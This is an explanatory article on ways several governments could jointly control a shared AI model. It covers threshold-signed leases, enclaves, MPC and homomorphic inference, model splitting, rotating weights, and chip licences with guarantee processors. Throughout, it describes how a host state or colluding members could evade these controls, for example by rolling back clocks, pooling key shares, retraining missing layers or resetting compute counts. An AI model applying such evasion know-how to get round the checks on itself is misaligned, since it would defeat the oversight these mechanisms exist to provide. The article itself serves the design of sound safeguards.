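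If four governments refused to renew, the model would stop within 24 hours. A one-hour lease would stop it sooner but would make a brief network failure much more disruptive. Starting the renewal halfway through a 24-hour lease gives the governments 12 hours to repair a broken connection.

The threshold also makes it less likely that outages will prevent a renewal. If each government's signing computer were offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one of the nine was offline at any given moment. Preventing a renewal would require four to be offline at once, and the chance of that would be only about one in 800,000. Real failures would be less independent, since one cyberattack or damaged cable could affect several governments at once.

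A renewal every 12 hours means 730 a year, too many for ministers or even their advisers to consider one by one. Each government would probably let its computer check the reports and sign automatically until an official told it to stop. A government would then keep consenting even if its officials stopped paying attention, although a broken computer would still count as a refusal. Officials in four capitals would have to intervene to stop the model.

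The governments can also force updates by refusing to renew the lease of a version with a known flaw. Even a small repair changes the program's measurement, so six governments have to approve the repaired version before it can receive the key. Until they do, they must choose between letting the flawed version run and having no model. They could shorten this wait by agreeing in advance on how quickly their experts will review urgent repairs.

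The host state controls the machine's ordinary clock and could set it back to prolong a lease, so the program needs a source of time that the host can't adjust. Alternatively, the governments could approve a fixed number of requests, such as 100,000, instead of a number of hours. If the enclave keeps both the count and the data key only in protected memory, the host state can't reset the count by restarting the machine, because a restart would also erase the key. However, a host that used the model sparingly could make an old approval last for months.

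A 2023 demonstration by the enclave company Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, put a request-based form of continuing consent into practice. Mithril's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a "custodian" that lends a model to an untrusted borrower. The borrower runs the model on its own premises, in an Intel SGX enclave that starts out empty. The custodian sends the model only after the enclave has proved to the custodian's server which program it is running and the two have agreed on an encryption key. The demonstration used COVIDNet, a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays.

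The custodian gave the borrower a fixed number of requests. Before each run of the model, the enclave checked with the custodian's server that some requests remained. If none did, the enclave refused to continue until the custodian granted more. It also refused every request if the custodian switched the server off, so the custodian could stop the model remotely at any moment.

Nine governments could use the same method, with six signatures replacing the custodian's reply, but they would have to approve requests in batches to avoid waiting for six governments every time somebody used the model. They would also need a different system from the one demonstrated. Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) warns that the demonstration was not necessarily ready for use, because it ran on ordinary Intel processors and some hardware attacks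 still needed a remedy. The institute imagined the United States leasing advanced models to its allies in this way. Because the lender keeps its own copy and decides alone when to cut the borrower off, this arrangement is easier to build than one among co-owners, but the borrower has no say.

A lease gives weaker protection than the encryption did before the release, because it works only if the program enforces the expiry date and the chip keeps the host out. A new report may not reveal an intruder, because the measurement usually describes the program as it was when the enclave loaded it. An attacker who later took control through a bug could still obtain a matching report. A one-day lease is also no safer than a one-year lease if the weights leak in the first 15 minutes.

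### Keeping a fine-tuned model under the same lock

Fine-tuning produces a second set of weights, which the original encryption does not cover. If the enclave released these unencrypted, the host state would have a model almost identical to the one the governments had locked up. The training program therefore has to encrypt the new weights before they leave the enclave.

Six of the nine governments would first approve the training program and release the original weights to an enclave running it. When training finished, the enclave would choose a new data key, encrypt the new weights with it and lock the data key with the governments' joint public key. It could do this without their help, because locking requires only the public key. Unlocking the new model would again require approval from six governments, which could insist on tests first.

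The joint public key has to be part of the program that the governments measure. If the host state could enter the key as a setting, it could substitute its own, and the enclave would encrypt the new model for the host alone. The enclave also has to use the joint key to encrypt the copies that a long training run saves every few hours in case a machine fails, since each copy contains a complete model. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, which can be enough to change how the model behaves. The program that runs the model would therefore have to reject any add-on that lacked the governments' approval.

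The enclave can also sign a record that links the hashes of the original weights, the training data, the training program and the resulting model. The governments could then confirm that a file described as a medical version of their model was trained on the approved data. They would still have to test the model to find out what it had learned.

Training inside enclaves could also prevent leftover copies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to protect its weights as soon as training begins, so that not even the owner has direct access to them. For the nine governments, this would mean that no unencrypted original ever existed outside the protected machines. The idea goes well beyond the guide's own design, which covers only inference and not training, fine-tuning or backups.

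### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE released an open format for many of these conditions, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). A manifest is a signed file that identifies a set of weights and lists the program measurements and hardware evidence that a machine must present to receive the key. According to Siddique's article for the Agentic AI Foundation, it is signed by the model's builder and by a custodian, which runs the service that releases the key. WCM also requires a machine that fails to renew on schedule to stop serving the model and wipe the key.

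To serve nine governments, the format would need a key service that accepts any six of nine signatures instead of one fixed pair. It would also have to prevent any single custodian from holding the whole key, because that custodian could release the model to anyone, whatever the manifest required.

The public version shows less than the description might suggest. In Siddique's example, the key service released a placeholder key to a program with an approved measurement and refused a program with a different measurement. Both programs presented artificial evidence, and the example used neither an enclave nor real weights. All 91 cases in the test suite passed, which indicates that the code follows its own rules. The cases cover signatures, key release, custody while the model runs and the origin of derived models. Help Net Security points out that the suite uses artificial certificates and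 skips the cryptographic checks on GPUs.

OPAQUE, reporting on its own product, says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers. The rule about wiping the key needs a separate test, because a program can record that it has erased a key while a copy remains in memory. Siddique acknowledges this gap and describes the test suite as a self-test, not an independent certification.

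### The cost in speed

Most of the extra work in an enclave comes from encrypting data as it moves between chips. In one common design, the CPU's enclave decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory. If the model fits on one GPU, the weights are transferred only once, when the model starts. After that, only prompts and answers need to move between the chips, and they are much smaller than the weights.

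The slowdown on a single GPU should therefore be small. Trask and colleagues put it at under 5%, but they took that figure from elsewhere and did not measure it in their trial. If it is right, 100 chips in enclaves would do the work of at least 95 ordinary ones, a loss that governments could easily accept in exchange for control over a shared model.

A large model is a harder case because it doesn't fit on one chip. The standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1,000-gigabyte model needs at least 13 of them. The chips exchange intermediate results throughout every forward pass, and encrypting that traffic could slow the model down for every word it writes. A figure for one chip therefore may not apply to a cluster.

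The connections between chips also affect security. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these connections out of their guide and treat the AI chip as a single device. Trask and colleagues warn that in a cluster, even the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about the model. The governments would also have to check every chip that handles the weights, because one unprotected GPU among thousands could expose its part of the model to the host state.

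## Can governments run a model that none of them holds?

An enclave holds the whole model on one machine, where a single flaw can expose it. Divided computation avoids this because the usable weights are never assembled in one place. Researchers have run language models with these methods in laboratory tests, but the models were small by current standards, and the strongest methods were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

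### Calculating with shares

In secure multi-party computation (MPC), each government holds a share of every weight and calculates directly with those shares. Suppose two governments share the weight 5, again working modulo 17. One holds 12 and the other holds 10. These add up to 22, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17.

To multiply the weight by a public input of 3, each government multiplies its own share by 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 17. The first gets 36, which leaves 2, and the second gets 30, which leaves 13. The two remainders add up to 15, which is the weight, 5, times 3. In a real model the governments would keep this result in shares and continue the computation, because anyone who knew both the 3 and the 15 could work out the weight.

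Adding shared numbers is just as easy. A model's layers mostly multiply numbers by weights and add up the products. If the input is public, each government can do its part of the first multiplications alone. After that, the numbers passing through the model are secret too, so the governments have to multiply one secret by another. They can't do this separately, because the product includes terms that combine one government's share of the weight with the other's share of the secret number.

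The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. The governments receive shares of all three before the run begins:

| | Government 1 | Government 2 | Total modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Hidden number | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| a | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| c | 15 | 9 | 7 |

Each government subtracts its share of a from its share of the weight and publishes the result. The results are 11 and 7, so everyone learns that the weight minus a is 1. The governments do the same with b and the hidden number and learn that the difference is 14. These differences give nothing away as long as a and b stay secret. The product is then

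weight × hidden number = c + 1 × b + 14 × a + 1 × 14

Each government can calculate its part of this sum from its own shares, and government 1 adds the final 14. They get 11 and 4, which add up to 15.

A triple is safe to use only once, since reusing it would reveal the difference between two secrets. Somebody also has to produce the triples, and *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) assumes a dealer that prepares such material in advance. A state that acted as dealer and saw the published 1 could add it to its own record of a, which is 4, and learn the weight. Nine governments that did not trust any dealer would have to generate the triples jointly, which would take more computing and more messages.

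### Why language models are hard to run this way

Current language models are transformers, which combine large multiplications with non-linear steps. These steps turn scores into proportions, keep numbers within a workable range and apply curved functions, which requires comparisons, exponentials and divisions. When a number is split into shares, the governments need a joint protocol even to find out whether it is negative. For example, −2 is the same as 15 modulo 17. If two governments hold the shares 12 and 3, neither can tell from its own share that the total represents a negative number.

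Fractions cause a similar problem. A computer might store 1.5 as 150 and 2.5 as 250. Their product, 37,500, has two digits too many, so the computer has to drop the last two. If each government dropped digits from its own share, the result could be badly wrong, because the shares may add up to more than the modulus.

The governments can replace these steps with longer chains of additions and multiplications or with special protocols, but both require extra preparation or messages. Ma and colleagues found that GPUs can do the ordinary multiplications quickly, and that the non-linear steps and the dropping of digits take up most of the remaining time. Their software completed whole runs 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as an earlier GPU system. But by default it treats the weights as public and hides only the user's input. Governments need to hide the weights too, which makes the ordinary multiplications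 slower.

Messages also take time to travel. For its tests, *Beyond Latency* (2026) uses a round trip of 70 milliseconds between distant sites and 0.02 milliseconds within one site. If a forward pass needed 1,000 exchanges in sequence, each lasting one round trip, the distant sites would spend 70 seconds waiting for every token. A connection that carried more data per second would not shorten that wait.

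### Consent inside the calculation

Despite its overhead, MPC suits joint authorisation well because every inference needs the share-holders' machines. If the governments use Shamir shares with a threshold of six for the weights, the hidden numbers and the triples, any six of the nine can complete a forward pass, but no fewer can. If four governments switch off their machines, the model stops before the next token, even without an expiry date or software on the host's machine to enforce the shutdown.

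The machines would take part automatically, as they would when renewing a lease, but their owners would still need to know what they were calculating. Most researchers want MPC to hide the input from the machines that process it, but a government has to read a request to judge it. If inputs were hidden, the ninth state could secretly use its partners' machines to search for flaws in the neighbour's power grid. The governments could require members to submit their requests openly, but members would then have to reveal their secrets to their partners.

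MPC does not protect the model if enough governments conspire. Any six of the nine can pool their shares, rebuild the weights and keep a permanent copy, and the other three may never find out. Approving a single question also takes six governments. Raising the threshold to eight would make such a conspiracy harder, but any two governments could then block any use of the model.

Many of the fastest protocols also assume "semi-honest" parties, which follow the instructions but may study everything they receive. A hostile government might send false numbers instead. Some protocols protect against this, but most speed tests measure the semi-honest versions.

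### Calculating on encrypted weights

With homomorphic encryption, one machine can do the whole calculation without seeing the weights. We can reuse the earlier example of threshold decryption among five governments, where the random number 3 gave the encrypting site the numbers 100 and 79. To encrypt the weight 5, the site multiplies 79 by the fifth power of 8, which is 14 modulo 103. The product is 76 modulo 103, so the encrypted weight is the pair 100 and 76.

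To multiply the hidden weight by 3, the host can raise both numbers to the power 3, which gives 76 and 93. Three governments then apply their key shares to the 76 and together produce 81. Dividing 93 by 81, modulo 103, gives 66, which is the fifteenth power of 8, so the answer is 15. The host has calculated 5 × 3 without handling the weight or the key.

This small scheme can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones. A language model with encrypted weights needs fully homomorphic encryption, which can also multiply two encrypted numbers. Recent tests mostly use CKKS, a scheme that packs thousands of numbers into each encrypted block. After a limited number of multiplications, the machine has to refresh the block, a step called bootstrapping. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which bootstrapping took 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds that a GPU needed for each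 layer.

Martic and colleagues pointed out that an untrusted party could train a model in encrypted form while several others controlled the model's use by sharing the key. In the nine-state case, the host would store the encrypted weights and do all the arithmetic, and six governments would have to help decrypt each answer. The host could run any computation but could not read the results alone.

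The host could trick the governments that decrypt the answers by sending them a block of encrypted weights and claiming that it was an answer. If they decrypted enough of these blocks, they would hand over the model. The governments would need proof that each block came from the approved calculation. Allen and colleagues describe verifiable computing, a family of techniques for proving that a machine ran a calculation correctly. Checking such a proof usually takes much less computation than repeating the calculation, but producing one for an encrypted language model would add to the already very large amount of computation needed to run it.

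Here too, six governments could misuse their shares to decrypt the weights themselves and keep them.

### Speed in 2025 and 2026

Published speeds come mainly from research on a different problem, hiding a customer's prompt from the company that runs the model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods for AI services, credits the MPC system PUMA with the first test on a model with 7 billion weights, and notes that most evaluations cover only much smaller models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives the speed of another MPC system, BumbleBee. *Comet* (2025) includes a test of MPC over a fast network, and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) spreads homomorphic encryption across several GPUs.

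| System | Weights | Time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (MPC) | 7 billion | About 5 minutes per token | Three semi-honest parties |
| BumbleBee (MPC) | 7 billion | About 8 minutes per token | Two parties, ordinary processors |
| MPC test in *Comet* | 7 billion | Over 60 minutes for 16 tokens | 5 gigabits per second, 512-token prompt |
| Cachemir (homomorphic) | 8 billion | 1.61 minutes per token | One A100 GPU, semi-honest parties |
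| TurboFHE (homomorphic) | 8 billion | 25.3 seconds to process a 128-token prompt | Eight H100 GPUs |

Communication took more than 90% of the time in the *Comet* test. Yu and colleagues got their figure by adding up separate measurements of the model's parts. The TurboFHE time covers only reading the prompt, so it doesn't show how quickly the model would write a long answer.

For comparison, *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) lists about 19 milliseconds per token for ordinary inference with a 70-billion-weight model on four H100s, or about 10 seconds for a 500-token answer. The same answer would take more than 13 hours at Cachemir's speed and nearly 42 hours at PUMA's, although those speeds are for models roughly a tenth of the size. The hardware differs, so the comparison is rough, but better chips alone would not close a several-thousandfold gap.

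The homomorphic figures also understate the computation needed for this purpose, because in both Cachemir and TurboFHE the server has the weights in readable form and only the customer's data is encrypted. A host that should not see the weights would have to multiply encrypted numbers by encrypted weights, which *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes as requiring substantially more computation. *Felid* (2026), a system for fine-tuning on encrypted data, multiplies by an encrypted matrix in the part of a transformer that sorts inputs into categories.

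Memory is another obstacle. *Cerium* (2025) treats an encrypted run of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 as a terabyte-scale task, whereas the unencrypted weights take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Developers of the strongest closed models generally don't publish the models' sizes, but open models have reached about a trillion weights. If Cachemir's time grew in proportion to size, a trillion-weight model would take more than three hours per token. Many large models save work by using only some of their weights for each token. Under encryption, the machine can't skip the unused weights without revealing which ones it uses, so much of that saving could disappear.

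Fine-tuning is slower still. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) tested a light form of training that learns a short addition to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second with an 80-millisecond delay, the standard method took 7,286.6 seconds per step under MPC, and the improved method took 211.3 seconds. A thousand steps would take 84 days with the standard method and about two and a half days with the improved one.

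Progress has been quick. You et al. ran BERT-Base, a small language model, in 24.6 seconds on one A100, compared with the 602 seconds the method's designers had reported. The often-repeated 2018 overheads from Martic et al., more than 24 times for MPC and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption, are now mainly of historical interest. They come from still older work and describe a single multiplication. MPC can slow a whole model by more than it slows one multiplication, even without network communication. In *Federated Inference* (2026), small neural networks ran about 50 to 200 times slower with MPC software on a single laptop.

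To run a large shared model today, governments would have to choose a weaker method, such as enclaves. According to the figures in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, enclaves reduce speed by less than 7%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls them the only pragmatic protection for language models.

### Splitting the model by layers

Model splitting, the method in the Alice and Bob example, is much faster because every machine works with ordinary numbers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) cites an existing system, Petals, that spreads a 70-billion-weight model over many machines and produces up to 6 tokens per second. The weakness of splitting is that one party can try to replace the layers it lacks.

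Martic and colleagues call this the problem of model completion. They assume that the attacker has all the training data and every weight except those held by the other party. The attacker fills the gap with random numbers and trains again. The hardness of completion is the average value of

training steps needed to regain a given performance ÷ steps the original training needed to reach it

for the fastest retraining method available. A hardness of 0.4 means that the attacker pays 40% of the original cost. At 1, having the rest of the model saves nothing.

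The attacker may settle for less than the original performance. If training reduced a model's error rate from 100% to 40%, an attacker who recovered 80% of that improvement would reach an error rate of 52%. The formula compares the attacker's cost of reaching that level with the cost of reaching it in the original training.

Martic and colleagues removed one layer or block at a time from five systems. AlexNet and ResNet50 recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A3C and Rainbow play Atari video games, and IMPALA performs tasks in a set of three-dimensional environments called DeepMind Lab. The last three learned by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards. The table gives the median hardness of full recovery, using the cheaper of the two main retraining methods:

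| System | Missing part | Weights in that part | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | One of seven layers | 34,944 to 16,781,312 | 0.39–0.44 |
| ResNet50 | One layer or block | 9,536 to 6,039,552 | 0.34–0.36 |
| A3C | First layer | 8,192 | 0.66 |
| A3C | Large fully connected layer | 1,179,648 | 0.33 |
| Rainbow | One of the first three layers | 8,192 to 36,864 | 0.70–0.71 |
| IMPALA | One of five layers | 432 to 3,538,944 | 0.39–0.51 |

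The size of the missing part made little difference to how hard it was to replace; the type of layer and its position mattered more. In A3C, the first layer contains under 1% of the weights but was twice as hard to replace as the fully connected layer, which contains 93%. The early layers in A3C were harder to replace because everything after them depends on their output. The researchers also found no significant difference in hardness between an AlexNet with 7.5 million weights and one with 54.7 million.

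Hardness also depended on the attacker's data. Rainbow stores its recent games and learns from them. When the attacker had the stored games of the fully trained system, hardness fell from about 0.7 to between 0.39 and 0.52. Governments that split a model would therefore have to protect the records of its behaviour as well as its layers.

These numbers are upper limits, since a cleverer attacker might find a faster method. The way the researchers retrained the models may also partly explain why results were similar across AlexNet's layers and across ResNet50's. They made the last planned cut to ResNet50's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, after 20,000 batches of data instead of the original 45,000. Performance often improves soon after such a cut, whichever layer is missing.

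Partial recovery can take far fewer resources. ResNet50 regained 80% of its original improvement with 1% to 8% of the resources first needed to reach that level. This might be enough for a state that cares more about having a useful model than a perfect one.

### What this means for transformers

The experiments did not include a transformer, so any estimate for current language models has to be based on similar networks. ResNet50 is the closest of the five tested, because it and transformers both have skip connections, which carry a block's input past the block and add it to the block's output. If one block is missing, the rest of the signal still gets through. Martic and colleagues found that partial recovery was easier in ResNet50 than in AlexNet, which has no skip connections. Withholding a single block from the middle of a transformer may therefore offer little protection.

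Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason and use tools, which might make full recovery harder. An attacker who has the training text but not the records from this later stage of training could probably restore general fluency sooner than those skills. This would need testing on a large model before anyone could rely on it.

A k-of-n rule weakens the protection further. If any six of nine states must be able to run the model, every group of five must lack at least one piece that the other four all hold. There are 126 groups of five, so the designers would have to cut the model into 126 pieces and give each piece to the four states outside one of those groups. Each state would hold 56 pieces, or 44% of the model if the pieces were equal. Any five states together would lack only one piece, less than 1% of the model, whereas under Shamir's scheme they would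 learn nothing from their shares.

Model splitting is much better suited to a rule that requires every member to take part. If nine states each held a different part, one state alone would lack eight-ninths of the model and would probably have to repeat most of the training. But eight states acting together would lack only one part, and any state could stop the model by withdrawing.

### Weights that keep changing

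If the parts of a split model move between machines, someone who holds different layers at different times can save each one and eventually assemble the whole model. Long and colleagues, at the company Pluralis Research, designed "unextractable protocol models" to prevent this by regularly changing the parts without changing what the model does.

Suppose two neighbouring layers have one weight each, 5 and 3, so together they multiply an input by 15. The holder of the first doubles its weight to 10 and the holder of the second halves its weight to 1.5, so the product is still 15. Later they use a factor of 4, and the weights become 40 and 0.375. A thief who combined the old 10 with the new 0.375 would get 3.75 instead of 15. In a real model, the factors are large random matrices, mostly rotations, and the two holders are supposed to delete them after each change.

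The method adds little overhead. Long and colleagues estimate that, with changes every 30 seconds, inference on a 1-billion-weight Llama model takes 3% longer and needs 10% more GPU memory. After 10,000 changes, the model predicted text as well as before. In training tests on three sizes of GPT-2, rotations left the final results almost unchanged, and training took 1.6% longer.

To test an attack, the researchers joined Llama layers saved at different times. The resulting model initially performed no better than a random one. Retraining it to a modest standard took at least 60% of the computing needed to reach that standard from scratch. The 40% that Martic and colleagues found in many settings is not directly comparable, because they removed only one part of a model, whereas here every boundary between layers was mismatched.

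Another attack takes much less effort, but it works only if the same input passes through the model at both times. The attacker can then compare the two sets of numbers at the boundary and solve for the combined change. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent in their system. The attack could be easier for a government that is allowed to submit its own prompts, so the nine states would have to examine it again.

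The system was designed for volunteers who pool their computers and share the revenue. It assumes that most of them are honest and that no attacker controls more than a small fraction of the machines. The estimated chance of collecting a compatible set of parts is

(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

where T is the number of changes, p is the attacker's fraction of the machines, R is the number of copies of each part, and S is the number of parts. This is tiny when p is tiny. With nine equal partners and three copies of each part, however, 3pR is already 1, and the estimate offers no reassurance.

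For governments, the method would be most useful after a theft or a departure, when it would make old layers incompatible with new ones, much as refreshing does for key shares. It also relies on holders deleting old factors. If the remaining neighbour secretly kept every factor since the departure, it could work out how to fit the old layer to its own. If the holders of all the parts copied them at the same moment, the changes would not protect the model. Long and colleagues tested the method only in simulations on single machines. They also warn that hiding the weights from everyone prevents safety inspections, which the nine governments would probably want before approving a new version.

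### Open files that need permission

OML, short for "open, monetizable and loyal", is a proposal to distribute a model openly while requiring its owner's authorisation for use. The nine governments could act as the owner and sign each authorisation jointly. Members would then run the model on their own machines, at close to normal speed if the authorisation check were simple, and no host would have a special position.

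Every user would have the file and could delete an ordinary signature check. Developers could instead train the model to respond properly only to prompts that contain a valid code, but further training might remove this behaviour, as it can remove other safeguards. To make unauthorised use impossible, they would need to scramble the model in a way that let it run without ever exposing a usable version. No practical method does this for a large language model without special hardware.

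A more modest version could help the owners detect misuse. Before distributing the model, they could train it to give unusual answers to a few secret prompts. If a suspicious service gave the same answers, they would have evidence that it was using their model. This could help against a company that sells access to the public, but a state that ran the model only inside its intelligence service would never have to answer the prompts.

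## Can the chips themselves demand a joint licence?

Split keys, enclaves and divided computation each protect a particular model, and they no longer help once a member has an unencrypted copy of the weights. Licensed chips restrict computing power instead. Each chip works only while it holds a current permission, and the nine governments could require six signatures on each permission.

Such a lock works only on chips built with it, but it covers everything those chips run, including a stolen copy of the shared model, a version one member has secretly fine-tuned, or a new model trained from scratch. It also covers weather forecasts and drug research on the same chips, so four governments that objected to one use of the model could halt a whole data centre.

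### How an offline licence works

O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a licence as a signed file that unlocks a set amount of work. They call the scheme offline licensing. The file can arrive on a memory stick, and the chip doesn't need an internet connection. With a single issuer, the scheme works as follows:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip a permanent device number and stores the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite.
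2. The chip's operator asks for a licence. The issuer writes the device number, a licence number and the permitted amount of work into a file and signs it.
3. The chip checks the signature with the stored key. It also checks that the device number is its own and that the licence number is higher than the last one it accepted.
4. A meter on the chip counts the work.
5. When the permitted amount runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the operator loads a new licence.

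The signature prevents forgery, the device number stops an operator from copying one licence to a thousand chips, and the licence number stops anyone from loading the same licence twice. The chip has to store the last licence number even when the power is off. Otherwise the operator could restart the chip and reuse an old licence.

The meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, energy, or clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Clock cycles are fairly easy to count and hard to falsify. A chip that ticks 2 billion times a second and runs continuously completes about 5.2 quadrillion cycles in 30 days. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that an operator could save up running time by secretly leaving chips idle, the same weakness as in an enclave lease that counts requests. An expiry date would again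 require a clock that the owner can't set back.

The issuer relies on the licence expiring because a command to stop might not reach the chip. The chip's owner controls the cables leading to it and could block the command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers refusing to renew a licence the only reliable remote off-switch.

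Existing hardware already does parts of this. Intel sells licences, under the name Intel On Demand, that unlock functions on some of its processors. Many computers also use Secure Boot, which checks the maker's signature on the firmware before the machine starts. Neither was built to resist a government that owns the chip and can attack it in a laboratory.

### What changes when six governments have to sign

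O'Gara and colleagues leave licences signed by several parties as an open research question. The signing itself should be easy. If 100,000 chips needed a new licence every month, each of the six governments would have to produce 100,000 signatures a month, which is routine work for a computer. With the quantum-resistant ML-DSA signatures described earlier, a month's signatures for the whole data centre would take about 1.5 gigabytes.

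Deciding which keys the chip should store is harder. If the factory writes nine public keys into unchangeable memory, the membership is fixed for the life of the chip. With a joint FROST signature, the governments could change the membership by redistributing the key shares, without changing the public key on the chip. But a chip with an unchangeable key would keep accepting forged signatures made with a large quantum computer. The governments could instead keep the keys in firmware and require joint signatures for any update to it.

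The threshold determines what the licence protects against. Petrie and colleagues mention schemes in which any one of several governments can issue a licence, and others that require a majority or all of them. If any one of the nine could license a chip, no group of rivals could shut down a member's data centre, but the ninth state could also license its own search for flaws in the neighbour's power grid. A six-of-nine rule prevents that, but it also lets any four governments shut down a data centre by withholding approval.

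Joint signing also helps governments know when no licence exists. A government can prove that it issued a licence by showing it, but Petrie and colleagues point out that it is much harder to prove that there isn't one. Under a six-of-nine rule, any four governments that have not signed know that no valid licence exists, because only five possible signers remain. They don't need to inspect the chip or believe the other five, as long as their own keys are safe.

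A high threshold also helps prevent conflicting licences. Any two groups of six among nine governments share at least three members, so at least three governments would have to sign both licences for the same period. With a threshold of four, two separate groups could each license the same chips without knowing how much work the other had allowed.

The length of a licence involves the same trade-off as the length of an enclave's lease. Petrie and Aarne use the example of three months, which could be long enough to finish the search of the power grid many times over after the six stopped agreeing. Shorter licences must be delivered more often, which is awkward for data centres that operators keep off the internet for security. A data diode, a connection that carries data in only one direction, could bring licences in without letting the weights out.

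Even a short licence allows a lot of computation. Suppose 10,000 chips each do 400 trillion useful operations per second. A 30-day licence would allow about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the amount at which a former US executive order required developers to report a training run. Running a model with 100 billion weights takes roughly 200 billion operations per token, so the same licence would let the chips process about 50 trillion tokens. The governments could use such licences to limit large training runs, but a search for software flaws would use only a tiny part of the allowance.

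### A second processor that enforces the rules

To set more precise rules, the governments would need something on the chip that can examine the work. Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, for this purpose in a three-part series commissioned by the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

The design adds a small guarantee processor to each AI chip or group of chips. In the strongest version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can read the traffic, encrypt what leaves and block work that breaks the rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both processors. If its sensors detect tampering, the enclosure erases the secret keys and may also destroy the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

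The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, and the processor installs a new version only if enough governments have signed it. An operator might refuse an update to keep the old rules, so each operating licence can require a minimum firmware version. An operator that doesn't update will then soon have no valid licence.

A guarantee processor would go further than an enclave by checking every program. An enclave protects the approved program, but the machine's owner can switch to a different one that has no restrictions. Petrie and Aarne conclude that software in enclaves can supply evidence of how chips were used but can't prevent other uses.

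For example, the governments might agree that no training run can exceed 10²⁶ operations without six signatures. A large run involves thousands of chips, none of which does enough work to break the rule by itself. In Petrie and Aarne's solution, data travels between chips with a log of the operations that went into it, listed by chip. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips exchanged only totals, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A can recognise its own 2,000 and keep the total at 3,000. For a million chips, the log would be about 30 megabytes.

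A member could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as if it were ordinary data. The guarantee processor could reject large files unless an auditor had examined them or registered their hashes months earlier. With a three-month wait and a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, a state would need ten runs and more than two years to reach 10²⁷.

The checks would also take up some computing power. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would use about 3% of the chip's computing capacity, and encrypting all traffic to and from its memory would use about 11%. These are rough estimates, and dedicated encryption hardware could reduce the load.

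### Letting a model move only to approved chips

The flexHEG authors use the term "controlled deployment" for a rule that lets a model run only on approved chips with specified safeguards. It combines the lock on the model with the lock on the computing power. If one of the nine governments wanted to run the shared model in its own data centre, a transfer could go like this:

1. The receiving device sends its identity and a signed statement of the rules it enforces.
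2. The guarantee processor at the sending end checks that six governments have approved the device and its rules.
3. It encrypts the weights so that only the receiving device can decrypt them.
4. The receiving device decrypts the weights inside its enclosure and runs the model with the required safeguards. Its own rules prevent it from passing the weights to an unapproved chip.

The governments could approve each transfer separately or give every device a list of permitted destinations in advance. The devices could also keep signed records of where they sent the weights, so that the governments could trace every copy.

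Controlled deployment would make the members less dependent on one host. All nine could run the model on their own territory, but they couldn't alter it or take the weights out. Petrie and colleagues even suggest giving another state irrevocable private access, so that a country without a leading model of its own would not fear losing the one it relied on. But the governments can't combine irrevocable access with continuing consent. Requiring regular renewal of each copy would make every member depend on its partners again, but without that requirement the partners couldn't withdraw a copy if they discovered a dangerous flaw.

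A chip can't determine what someone will do with an answer. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a user who searches for software vulnerabilities to repair them from one who wants to exploit them, so six governments would still have to judge such requests.

A rule about size is easier to enforce but has gaps. A developer could divide a system into several smaller models that each stay under the limit and send each question to the most suitable one. Petrie and colleagues expect this to weaken the system, so lower limits could compensate. They also suggest combining the chip's checks with developers' reports on what each model is for.

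### What exists and what is still a design

The parts of a full flexHEG system are at very different stages. The table relies mainly on accounts from 2025:

| Part | Stage |
|---|---|
| Firmware signed by the manufacturer | In commercial use |
| Licences that unlock chip functions | In commercial use |
| Chips that prove their identity | In commercial use |
| Location checks for AI chips | Demonstrated on Nvidia H100s |
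| Enclosures that respond to tampering | On sale for cryptographic processors |
| Guarantee processor | Prototype based on power measurements |
| Automatic checks on large training runs | Design |
| Controlled deployment with flexHEGs | Design |
| Licences signed by several governments | Open research question |

The enclosures on sale would need considerable changes. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard for cryptographic equipment. These protect small processors, whereas an Nvidia B200 chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat. Its enclosure would have to let air or liquid coolant through without letting an attacker insert a probe.

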